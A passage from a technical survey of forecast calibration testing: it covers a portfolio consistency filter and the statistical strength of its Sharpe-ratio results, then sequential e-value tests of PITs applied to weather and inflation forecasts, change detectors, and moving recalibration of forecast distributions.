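| After the second crash score | 5.5 | 17.1 |
| 10 forecasts later | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 17 forecasts later | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 37 forecasts later | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 38 forecasts later | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The weighted test rejects the forecasts only one period before the unweighted test does, a difference that would be hard to see on a graph covering 18 years. But it stops rejecting them after 17 forecasts, or about 16 months, while the unweighted test takes almost three years.

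The example leaves out a crash's effect on later forecasts. Each forecast uses six years of past returns, so the crash still widens the forecast distributions for three years after the unweighted test stops including it. If the market is calm by then, the forecasts may be too wide.

This may be why no portfolio passed in July 2015. The test covered forecasts from the previous three years, most of which were still based on histories that included the 2008 crash. The market was much calmer by then. The four-week returns of the portfolio with the best past record had a standard deviation of 3.1% from April 2012, compared with 5.0% over the previous 15 years. Meade and colleagues wrote that moving to cash would be rational when no portfolio is consistent, but there is no obvious reason to sell a portfolio that is safer than forecast. An investor can check the fitted mean and variance to see which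 way the forecasts failed.

### Investing in consistent portfolios

To see whether the filter was useful, Meade and colleagues compared two strategies. Strategy A always bought the portfolio with the highest past Sharpe ratio. They calculated this ratio as the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, without the usual step of first subtracting the return on a safe asset. Strategy B bought the consistent portfolio with the highest past Sharpe ratio, or held cash at zero interest if no portfolio was consistent.

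The table shows the results for all six values of γ, both in the first 200 four-week periods, which were used to choose γ, and in the last 43, from April 2012 to July 2015. The ratios are for four-week returns, so they are lower than the annual ratios that investors usually quote.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, first 200 periods | Average return, last 43 | Standard deviation, last 43 | Sharpe ratio, last 43 |
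|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no filter) | 0.087 | 0.55% | 3.06% | 0.179 |
| B, γ = 0.90 | 0.086 | 0.70% | 2.69% | 0.261 |
| B, γ = 0.92 | 0.116 | 0.61% | 2.57% | 0.240 |
| B, γ = 0.94 | 0.139 | 0.70% | 2.51% | 0.279 |
| B, γ = 0.96 | 0.129 | 0.78% | 2.59% | 0.302 |
| B, γ = 0.98 | 0.079 | 0.61% | 2.70% | 0.224 |
| B, γ = 1.00 (unweighted) | 0.113 | 0.59% | 2.80% | 0.211 |

With the chosen γ of 0.94, Strategy B had a Sharpe ratio of 0.279 in the last 43 periods, compared with 0.211 for the unweighted filter and 0.179 for Strategy A. It earned a higher average return than either, with less risk. These results are more convincing than those for the first 200 periods because the last 43 were not used to choose γ.

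### How strong the evidence is

Forty-three periods are too few to measure a Sharpe ratio accurately. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the sampling distribution of the ratio. For n independent normal returns and a ratio of S, the standard error is approximately

√[(1 + S²/2)/n].

With S = 0.279 and n = 43, the standard error is 0.155, which is larger than the gap of 0.100 between the weighted strategy and Strategy A. Skewed returns can make the estimate less accurate. Slides published by QWAFAFEW (2017), a society of quantitative investment analysts, give a formula that allows for skewness. If the strategy's returns were as skewed as weekly returns on the Dow Jones index (−0.81), the standard error would be about 0.17.

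The two strategies invest in the same shares, so some of the error cancels out when they are compared. For normal returns with a correlation of ρ between the strategies, the standard error of the gap is approximately

√{[2 − 2ρ + ½(S₁² + S₂² − 2S₁S₂ρ²)]/n}.

The gap of 0.100 would be significant at the 5% level only if the correlation ρ were about 0.95 or higher. Meade and colleagues do not report ρ, but it is probably lower, because Strategy B can hold cash or a different portfolio while Strategy A is fully invested. If ρ were 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.10, and a gap of this size would take about 163 periods, or more than 12 years, to become significant. The relevant gap for judging γ is the one between the weighted and unweighted filters, which is only 0.068.

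Even this calculation may understate the uncertainty. In *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) showed that the usual test for a difference between two Sharpe ratios is not valid when returns have fat tails or their volatility clusters over time. They recommended a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive returns from both strategies together. Meade and colleagues cite this method but do not report a test of their own results.

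The results also do not vary smoothly with γ. In the first 200 periods, the strategy did better than with no filter when γ was 0.96 or 1.00, but worse when it was 0.98. Neighbouring values of γ give similar weights, so this probably reflects a few periods in which a small change in the statistic moved the investor to a different portfolio or into cash. All six versions beat Strategy A in the last 43 periods, but their results are not independent because they come from the same 30 shares in the same market.

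Another problem is that the shares were chosen with hindsight. Meade and colleagues started from the members of the Dow Jones index in March 2015 and replaced four that lacked a full price history with former members. Of the 30 companies, 13 joined the index only after the first evaluation date in December 1996. Apple, for example, joined in 2015. Companies often join an index after their shares have done well, and an investor in 1996 could not have known which shares would do well.

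The effect of such hindsight can be large. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) compared two equally weighted portfolios from January 2001 to December 2006. The portfolio of companies that were in the S&P 500 at the start returned 2.3% a year, while the portfolio of those in it at the end returned 6.4%. From 1973 to 2007, a portfolio of the companies in the Dow Jones at the end of the period returned 7.8% a year, compared with 5.7% for the index.

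This bias probably matters less for comparing the strategies, since both chose from the same shares. It is also weaker in the last 43 periods, because only Apple and Nike joined the index after April 2012. But leaving out companies that collapsed removes some of the most extreme returns, so the consistency region might have been smaller with shares chosen in real time.

The assumption that cash earns nothing hardly affects the last 43 periods, because the rate on three-month US Treasury bills was below 0.1% a year from 2012 to 2015 (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *3-Month Treasury Bill Secondary Market Rate, Discount Basis*). From 1997 to 2011, however, the rate averaged 2.8%, or about 0.21% every four weeks. Subtracting this from Strategy A's returns would halve its Sharpe ratio for the first 200 periods, to about 0.044. The effect on Strategy B depends on how often it held cash,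 which Meade and colleagues do not report.

They also did not deduct trading costs or compare the filter with a simpler rule, such as holding fewer shares after a volatile month. Such a rule might have achieved much of the same reduction in risk without testing the forecasts.

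## Sequential tests and moving estimates of calibration, 2023 to 2026

Most of the tests so far are applied once, to a completed sample. A bank or central bank that issues forecasts continually would rather check them as the outcomes arrive and act as soon as they fail. Statisticians have since developed tests of PITs whose false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit however often the evaluator checks the results. Related work uses a running estimate of the PITs' distribution to correct the next forecast.

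### Testing again every month

Suppose a bank issues daily forecasts and tests at the end of each month, at the 5% level, whether the average normal score so far is zero. Each test has a 5% chance of rejecting correct forecasts, so the probability of at least one false rejection rises with repeated testing, to about 8% after two months, 14% after five, 19% after ten and roughly a third after five years. If the bank never stops testing, a false rejection is certain eventually. The Berkowitz test has the same problem, because its critical values are valid only if the sample size does not depend on the data.

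*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary p-value calculated at that point is invalid because the data determined when to calculate it, a problem statisticians call optional stopping. But if the forecaster waits for the full year and the bias reverses in the second half, the errors may cancel and the test may miss them.

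### Betting against the forecasts

Arnold and colleagues use e-values to avoid the problem. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an e-value reaches 20 is at most 1/20 if the null hypothesis is true, so an evaluator can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level when the e-value is 20 or more.

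An e-value can be read as the payout of a bet. A gambler who doubts the forecasts chooses a density f on the interval from 0 to 1 and stakes one unit on the next PIT. The bet pays f(u) if the PIT is u. With f(u) = 2u, for example, a PIT of 0.8 pays 1.6 and a PIT of 0.2 pays 0.4. If the forecasts are correct, the PIT is uniform and the expected payout is the area under f, which is 1 for any density. The gambler can make money on average only if the PITs are not uniform and f resembles their true distribution.

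If the gambler reinvests everything in each new bet, the capital after t bets is the product of the payouts so far,

e_t = f₁(u₁) × f₂(u₂) × … × f_t(u_t).

The gambler may base each density on all the earlier PITs but must choose it before seeing the next PIT. If the forecasts are correct, the expected capital stays at 1.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, bounds the chance that the capital ever becomes large:

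P(e_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. No stopping rule can raise the expected capital above 1 in a fair game. If p is the probability of ever reaching 1/α, then p × 1/α is at most 1, so p is at most α. An evaluator can therefore check the product after every outcome, for as long as they like. If they reject the forecasts when it first reaches 20, the chance of ever rejecting correct forecasts is at most 5%.

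### The beta test

Any choice of densities gives a valid test, but a poor choice gives one with little power. Arnold and colleagues use the beta family,

f(u) = u^(a−1) × (1 − u)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area equal to 1. With a = b = 1 this is the uniform density. It is U-shaped when both parameters are below 1, which suits forecasts that are too narrow, and humped when both are above 1, which suits forecasts that are too wide. Unequal parameters tilt it, as a bias would.

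Before each outcome, the evaluator fits the beta parameters a and b to all the earlier PITs by maximum likelihood. The next e-value is the fitted density at the new PIT, which is the likelihood ratio of the fitted beta to the uniform. The test sets the first ten e-values to 1 because a fit to fewer than ten PITs is unstable, and it skips any PIT of exactly 0 or 1, which would make the fit fail. Arnold and colleagues trace the idea of betting on a running maximum-likelihood estimate to Abraham Wald's 1947 book on sequential analysis.

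The ten invented PITs from the worked example of the Berkowitz test can serve as the starting sample. The fitted beta has a = 0.505 and b = 0.556, which is U-shaped, with B(a, b) = 2.90. If the eleventh PIT is 0.02, its e-value is

0.02^(−0.495) × 0.98^(−0.444) / 2.90 = 6.93 × 1.01 / 2.90 = 2.41.

The evaluator then adds this PIT to the sample, fits the beta again and repeats the calculation for the next outcome.

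| Period | a and b, from earlier PITs | New PIT | E-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.505 and 0.556 | 0.02 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 12 | 0.450 and 0.566 | 0.98 | 1.77 | 4.27 |
| 13 | 0.450 and 0.484 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 2.61 |

The two extreme PITs raise the product because the earlier PITs had already suggested that the forecasts were too narrow. The third PIT lowers it because that PIT is near the middle, where the fitted density is below 1. The product is 2.61, which is weak evidence and far below 20.

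### Two likelihood ratios

The Berkowitz test also uses a likelihood ratio, and in large samples its two-restriction version has the same threshold. A chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2), so the 5% critical value is 2 ln 20, or 5.99. The test therefore rejects when the fitted normal model makes the scores more than 20 times as likely as the standard normal does.

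The tests differ in when they choose the alternative. The Berkowitz test fits the alternative to the same scores used in the test, so its likelihood ratio can never fall below 1. If the forecasts are correct, the probability that this ratio exceeds x at one date fixed in advance is about 1/x. A ratio with this distribution has an infinite expected value, so it is not an e-value, whose expected value can be at most 1. The sequential test fixes its alternative before each outcome, so its ratio can fall below 1. If the forecasts are correct, the probability that its ratio ever exceeds x, at any date, is at most 1/x.

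In the worked example, the Berkowitz statistic is 3.9 after 10 forecasts, 5.7 after 11, 7.0 after 12 and 6.1 after 13. An evaluator who ran the test after every forecast would have stopped at the twelfth and reported a rejection at the 5% level, but the false-alarm rate of that procedure is higher than 5%.

The sequential guarantee makes the test slower. An evaluator can build a sequential test from normal scores by betting on each score with a normal distribution fitted to the earlier ones. If the variance of the scores is 2 from the start, then, ignoring noise, the Berkowitz statistic passes its critical value after 20 forecasts. The sequential version needs about 39, because the evaluator places no bets on the first ten and then loses some money while the estimates are still inaccurate.

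The beta test also ignores the order of the PITs when it fits its density, so it has essentially no power against PITs that are uniform but dependent. The version with normal scores could also test for autocorrelation by predicting each score from the previous one.

### Power, and a bias that reversed

Arnold and colleagues compared the beta test with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 5,000 simulated samples of 360 forecasts for each combination of errors in the mean and variance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected bias more often than the beta test but wrong spreads less often. The sequential test was competitive only because it could reject at any time during the sample. When judged only by its final e-value, it rejected wrong forecasts less often than the ordinary test did.

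Being able to stop a test early matters most when miscalibration changes direction. Arnold and colleagues evaluated forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain for 22 German weather stations, with 1,855 to 1,896 days for each. They used the first year solely to estimate the density of the PITs. For this large data set, they replaced the beta density with a kernel density, a smoothed histogram that can take almost any shape.

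The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin, in northern Germany, were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed around the end of 2011. The e-value was above 10 million at that point but ended close to zero, and the histogram of the forecasts looked nearly flat. An evaluator who rejected the forecasts in 2011 would have been right, since correct forecasts have at most a one in 10 million chance of ever producing an e-value that high.

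The e-value later fell even though the forecasts had not improved, because the gambler was still betting on the old bias and lost money when the new one appeared. A falling e-value can therefore mean either that the forecasts are now correct or that they are wrong in a new way. To tell these apart, Arnold and colleagues plot the recent PITs next to the density fitted to the earlier ones.

### Forecasts several periods ahead

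Correct forecasts for h periods ahead can have dependent PITs when they are issued fewer than h periods apart, so multiplying all the e-values together is no longer valid. Arnold and colleagues split the PITs into h subsequences. For three-month forecasts issued monthly, the first subsequence contains months 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the other two start at months 2 and 3. The evaluator fits a separate beta distribution to each subsequence, multiplies the e-values within it and averages the h products.

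The average is an e-value at any date fixed in advance, but Ville's inequality does not apply to it directly because someone who stops in a given month already knows part of what will determine the outcomes of the forecasts still open. To allow continuous monitoring, the test averages the highest value each subsequence has reached so far. It rejects when this average reaches e × ln(h)/α (e is 2.718). At the 1% level, the threshold is about 300 for three-month forecasts and 675 for twelve-month forecasts, compared with 100 for one-month forecasts.

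Splitting the forecasts into subsequences considerably reduces the test's power. With 164 year-ahead forecasts issued monthly, each of the 12 subsequences has only 13 or 14 forecasts for estimating how they are miscalibrated.

### Inflation forecasts for three economies

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the test to monthly forecasts of annual inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They estimated nine models on the first 40% of each data set and updated them every month until April 2025. This left 470 months for evaluation in the United States, 305 in Switzerland and 175 in the euro area.

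The table covers eight of the models at the one-month horizon. The no-change model centres a normal distribution on the latest inflation rate, and the rolling mean centres one on the average of the last 20 months. The autoregression predicts the next change in inflation from the last one. The three Bayesian vector autoregressions (BVARs) forecast about 20 economic series together and differ in their priors. The dynamic factor model summarises such series in a few common factors, and the random forest combines many decision trees. Each cell gives the p-value of the full-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then the highest e-value reached at any time. Grob and colleagues treat an e-value of 100 as a clear rejection.

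| Model | United States | Euro area | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.158; 1,870 | 0.657; 1,210 | 0.198; 2.1 |
| Rolling mean | below 0.001; 2 × 10³⁴ | 0.147; 3 × 10⁷ | 0.021; 3 × 10⁹ |
| Autoregression | 0.260; 18,200 | 0.517; 200 | 0.109; 1.4 |
| BVAR, diffuse prior | 0.395; 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.225; 3 × 10²² | 0.864; 200 |
| BVAR, Minnesota prior | 0.381; 2 × 10²² | 0.205; 1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.871; 203 |
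| BVAR, Normal-Wishart prior | 0.307; 6 × 10³⁰ | 0.161; 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.966; 20,000 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.097; 97,000 | 0.815; 2 × 10⁷ | 0.055; 1.4 |
| Random forest | below 0.001; 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.004; 113 | below 0.001; 1 × 10⁷ |

(The text of the study gives the p-value for the American factor model as 0.97, but its table of results has 0.097.)

The tests disagree most about the BVARs, whose forecasts were too narrow. The e-values rose sharply in the United States during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and in the euro area during the inflation surge of 2021–22. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the BVARs at this horizon. A few outcomes far in the tails hardly change the gap it measures.

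The factor model for the euro area is the clearest example of a late failure. Its e-value stayed near 1 for most of the sample, began to climb in late 2022 and reached about 20 million, although the full-sample p-value was 0.815. In the United States, the evidence against the factor model and the autoregression came mostly from the 1990s. The factor model's forecasts were too wide then and too narrow in the early 2000s, so the errors partly cancelled over the whole period.

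A single extreme outcome can greatly increase the e-value, because a U-shaped beta density has no upper limit near 0 and 1. With a = b = 0.5, one PIT of 10⁻¹² multiplies the e-value by about 300,000. An e-value of 10³⁰ may therefore reflect a few outcomes to which the model gave almost no probability, rather than hundreds of bad forecasts, though underestimating even a few outcomes this badly is a serious fault in a model of inflation risk.

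The values near 100 or 200 are less convincing. Nine models, four horizons and three economies make 108 tests, so a Bonferroni correction to keep the chance of any false rejection below 5% would raise the threshold to 2,160. The American BVARs easily exceed it, but the euro-area autoregression, the euro-area random forest and two of the three Swiss BVARs do not.

Grob and colleagues conclude that the no-change model and the autoregression were surprisingly well calibrated. This holds in Switzerland, where neither model had an e-value above 5.2 at any horizon. But in the other two economies, both models had e-values above 100 at one month, and the e-value for the autoregression's year-ahead forecasts for the euro area reached about 200,000.

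At longer horizons, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test sometimes gives stronger evidence of miscalibration than the sequential test. For year-ahead forecasts in the United States, the no-change model had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value of 0.003 but a highest e-value of only 40. For the rolling mean in the euro area, the figures were 0.010 and 5.1. The sequential test may have missed real faults because it split the data 12 ways. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values may also be too small, because the test assumes independent PITs and these forecasts overlap.

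The BVARs also failed badly at the longer horizons, with e-values as high as 3 × 10⁷⁹ for six-month forecasts in the euro area. Part of the failure may come from how Grob and colleagues built the forecasts. They added up the variances of the predicted monthly changes as if the errors were independent, which makes the distribution too narrow when errors in one direction tend to persist.

The test failed to detect poor calibration in the ninth model, which used the last 20 inflation rates as its forecast distribution. About 10% of new rates should have fallen outside the range of those 20, but in the euro area 46% did at the one-month horizon. A histogram would have clearly shown this miscalibration, yet the highest reported e-value was 1.00. Either the fitted alternative was very poor or the calculation contains an error.

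### Slow reactions and restarted tests

The fitted density gives every past PIT the same weight, so it changes slowly after a long calm period. When the American factor model's forecasts went from too wide to too narrow, the fitted density still reflected the earlier, too-wide forecasts, and the e-value fell.

The bets also lose a little on average while the forecasts are correct, because the fitted density they are based on is never exactly uniform. After 450 correct forecasts, the version with normal scores typically has about 2% of its capital left. If the variance of the scores then doubles, it needs about 140 more forecasts for its capital to reach 20, ignoring other noise, compared with about 85 for a single Berkowitz test.

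The obvious remedy is to restart the betting, and Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed general methods that start a new series of bets in every period, each with one unit of capital. One version adds up the current capital of all the series, and another takes the largest. These correspond respectively to the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and the CUSUM, two older methods of detecting change.

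The total is no longer an e-value, because a new unit enters every period, and a false alarm will come eventually. But if the evaluator raises an alarm when the total reaches 500, correct forecasts are guaranteed to last at least 500 periods on average before a false alarm. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes this average and the delay in detecting a real change as standard measures of performance.

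In the example above, the series that starts at the change fits its density only to the new scores, so it would reach 500 after about 60 forecasts whether the change came after 450 periods or 4,500. According to Shin and colleagues, an evaluator who instead wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm has to accept a detection delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

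These methods have uses beyond forecasting, but they work well with one-step PITs because the distribution of the PITs under the null hypothesis is known exactly. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) lists recent work on locating a change after the alarm, which a forecaster would need to do before deciding which data to discard.

### Correcting the forecasts as calibration changes

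A forecaster can also use the estimated density of the PITs to correct the next forecast. Wu and Griffin do this with an increasing curve τ_t that runs from 0 to 1, replacing the original forecast distribution F_t(y) with τ_t(F_t(y)). For instance, if 30% of recent outcomes fell below the forecast's 10% quantile, the curve should raise 0.1 to about 0.3.

The correction multiplies the forecast density at the outcome by the slope of the curve at the PIT. The log score therefore changes by

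ln τ_t′(u_t).

The slope τ_t′ is a density on the interval from 0 to 1, and the forecaster fixes it before seeing the outcome. So τ_t′(u_t) is an e-value, and the total gain in log score is the logarithm of the gambler's capital. A correction therefore improves the total log score exactly when the corresponding bets make money against the original forecasts.

On average, the gain from correcting the forecasts in any period cannot exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT's distribution from the uniform. If the forecasts are nearly calibrated, there is little to gain, and errors in estimating the correction curve can make them worse.

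Earlier methods estimated one curve from all past PITs. Wu and Griffin let its parameters, θ, move after every outcome. The parameters are the sum of a slow part and a fast part, which follow

θ_slow(t+1) = θ_slow(t) + κ_slow × r_t × ∇_t,
θ_fast(t+1) = φ × θ_fast(t) + κ_fast × r_t × ∇_t.

Here ∇_t is the gradient, or "score", of ln τ_t′(u_t), the direction in which a small change in the parameters would have most improved the latest forecast. The factor r_t divides it by its typical recent size, and each κ sets the length of the step. Past updates persist in the slow part but shrink towards zero in the fast part, because φ is below 1. The fast part can therefore follow a temporary fault without being permanently changed by it.

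For a beta density that starts at a = b = 1, the gradient is proportional to 1 + ln u for a and 1 + ln(1 − u) for b. At a PIT of u = 0.02, these expressions equal −2.9 and 0.98, so the update lowers a and raises b. This moves probability towards low outcomes in the next forecast.

Nobody knows the best speed in advance, so Wu and Griffin run five versions at once, from one that never changes to one that adapts rapidly, and average the five curves with weights based on recent performance. They also try a spline, a more flexible curve that can correct PIT distributions with several peaks.

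Even a fast update can respond to a change only after it has affected some outcomes. A further version adds a small neural network that makes an initial correction based on features of the current forecast's shape, such as its spread, skewness and tails. This can help when the forecast is a weighted average of several models, because the combined forecast widens as soon as the models disagree.

### When a moving correction helps

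Wu and Griffin simulated seven kinds of fault, each ten times over about 2,000 periods. When the fault was constant, a single curve fitted to all past PITs did best, and the score-driven update's log score was worse by 0.015 to 0.021 per period. The update also did worse in four of the five other cases, because much of the fault was persistent or the update responded to changes too late.

The score-driven update outperformed the single curve when the forecasts switched between too narrow and too wide, by 0.091 per period with the beta and 0.072 with the spline. The two errors largely cancelled in the histogram, so the single curve made only a small correction. After a switch to forecasts that were too wide, the version with the neural network improved the log score by about 0.2 in the first period, while the improvement from the update alone stayed near zero for at least 30 periods.

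Moving corrections can make the corrected PITs correlated, because each correction curve depends on earlier PITs. In one simulation, the original forecasts passed the Ljung–Box test of independence at an average of 7.1 of 12 settings for discounting the models' past performance, but at none after a moving beta correction.

Wu and Griffin combined 32 models of monthly returns on nine currencies against the dollar, using data from June 1990 to July 2020. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the original forecasts for any currency. No correction improved the log score significantly at the 5% level, and some made it significantly worse. For example, the single spline lowered the score by about 0.04 a month for the Canadian dollar and the Norwegian krone.

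Bayesian predictive synthesis, a second way of combining the models, gave distributions that appeared too wide, and the correction was more useful for these. The score-driven beta raised the log score by 0.051 a month for both the euro and the yen and by 0.043 for the Swiss franc. These gains were statistically significant, but the changes for most of the other currencies were small and insignificant.

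The combined forecasts of US inflation tended to be too high and passed the Berkowitz test only after correction. The single beta curve raised the log score by only 0.032 a quarter and the score-driven beta by only 0.026, and neither gain was significant. The single spline lowered the score by 0.045. Over roughly 150 quarters, the two beta gains give final e-values of about 120 and 50. Both are above 20, so the bets detected the miscalibration, but the moving curve had no advantage over the fixed one.

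The moving beta improved the 95% forecast intervals. Their average penalty, which combines the width of an interval with the size of any misses, fell 9%, from 1.456 to 1.331.

Over the last 100 quarters, correction often made the forecasts worse. The single spline lowered the log score of the original combination by 0.133 a quarter, and both single curves significantly worsened the forecasts from Bayesian predictive synthesis. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had not rejected either set of forecasts over this shorter period. The moving corrections did less damage, and none changed the log score significantly.
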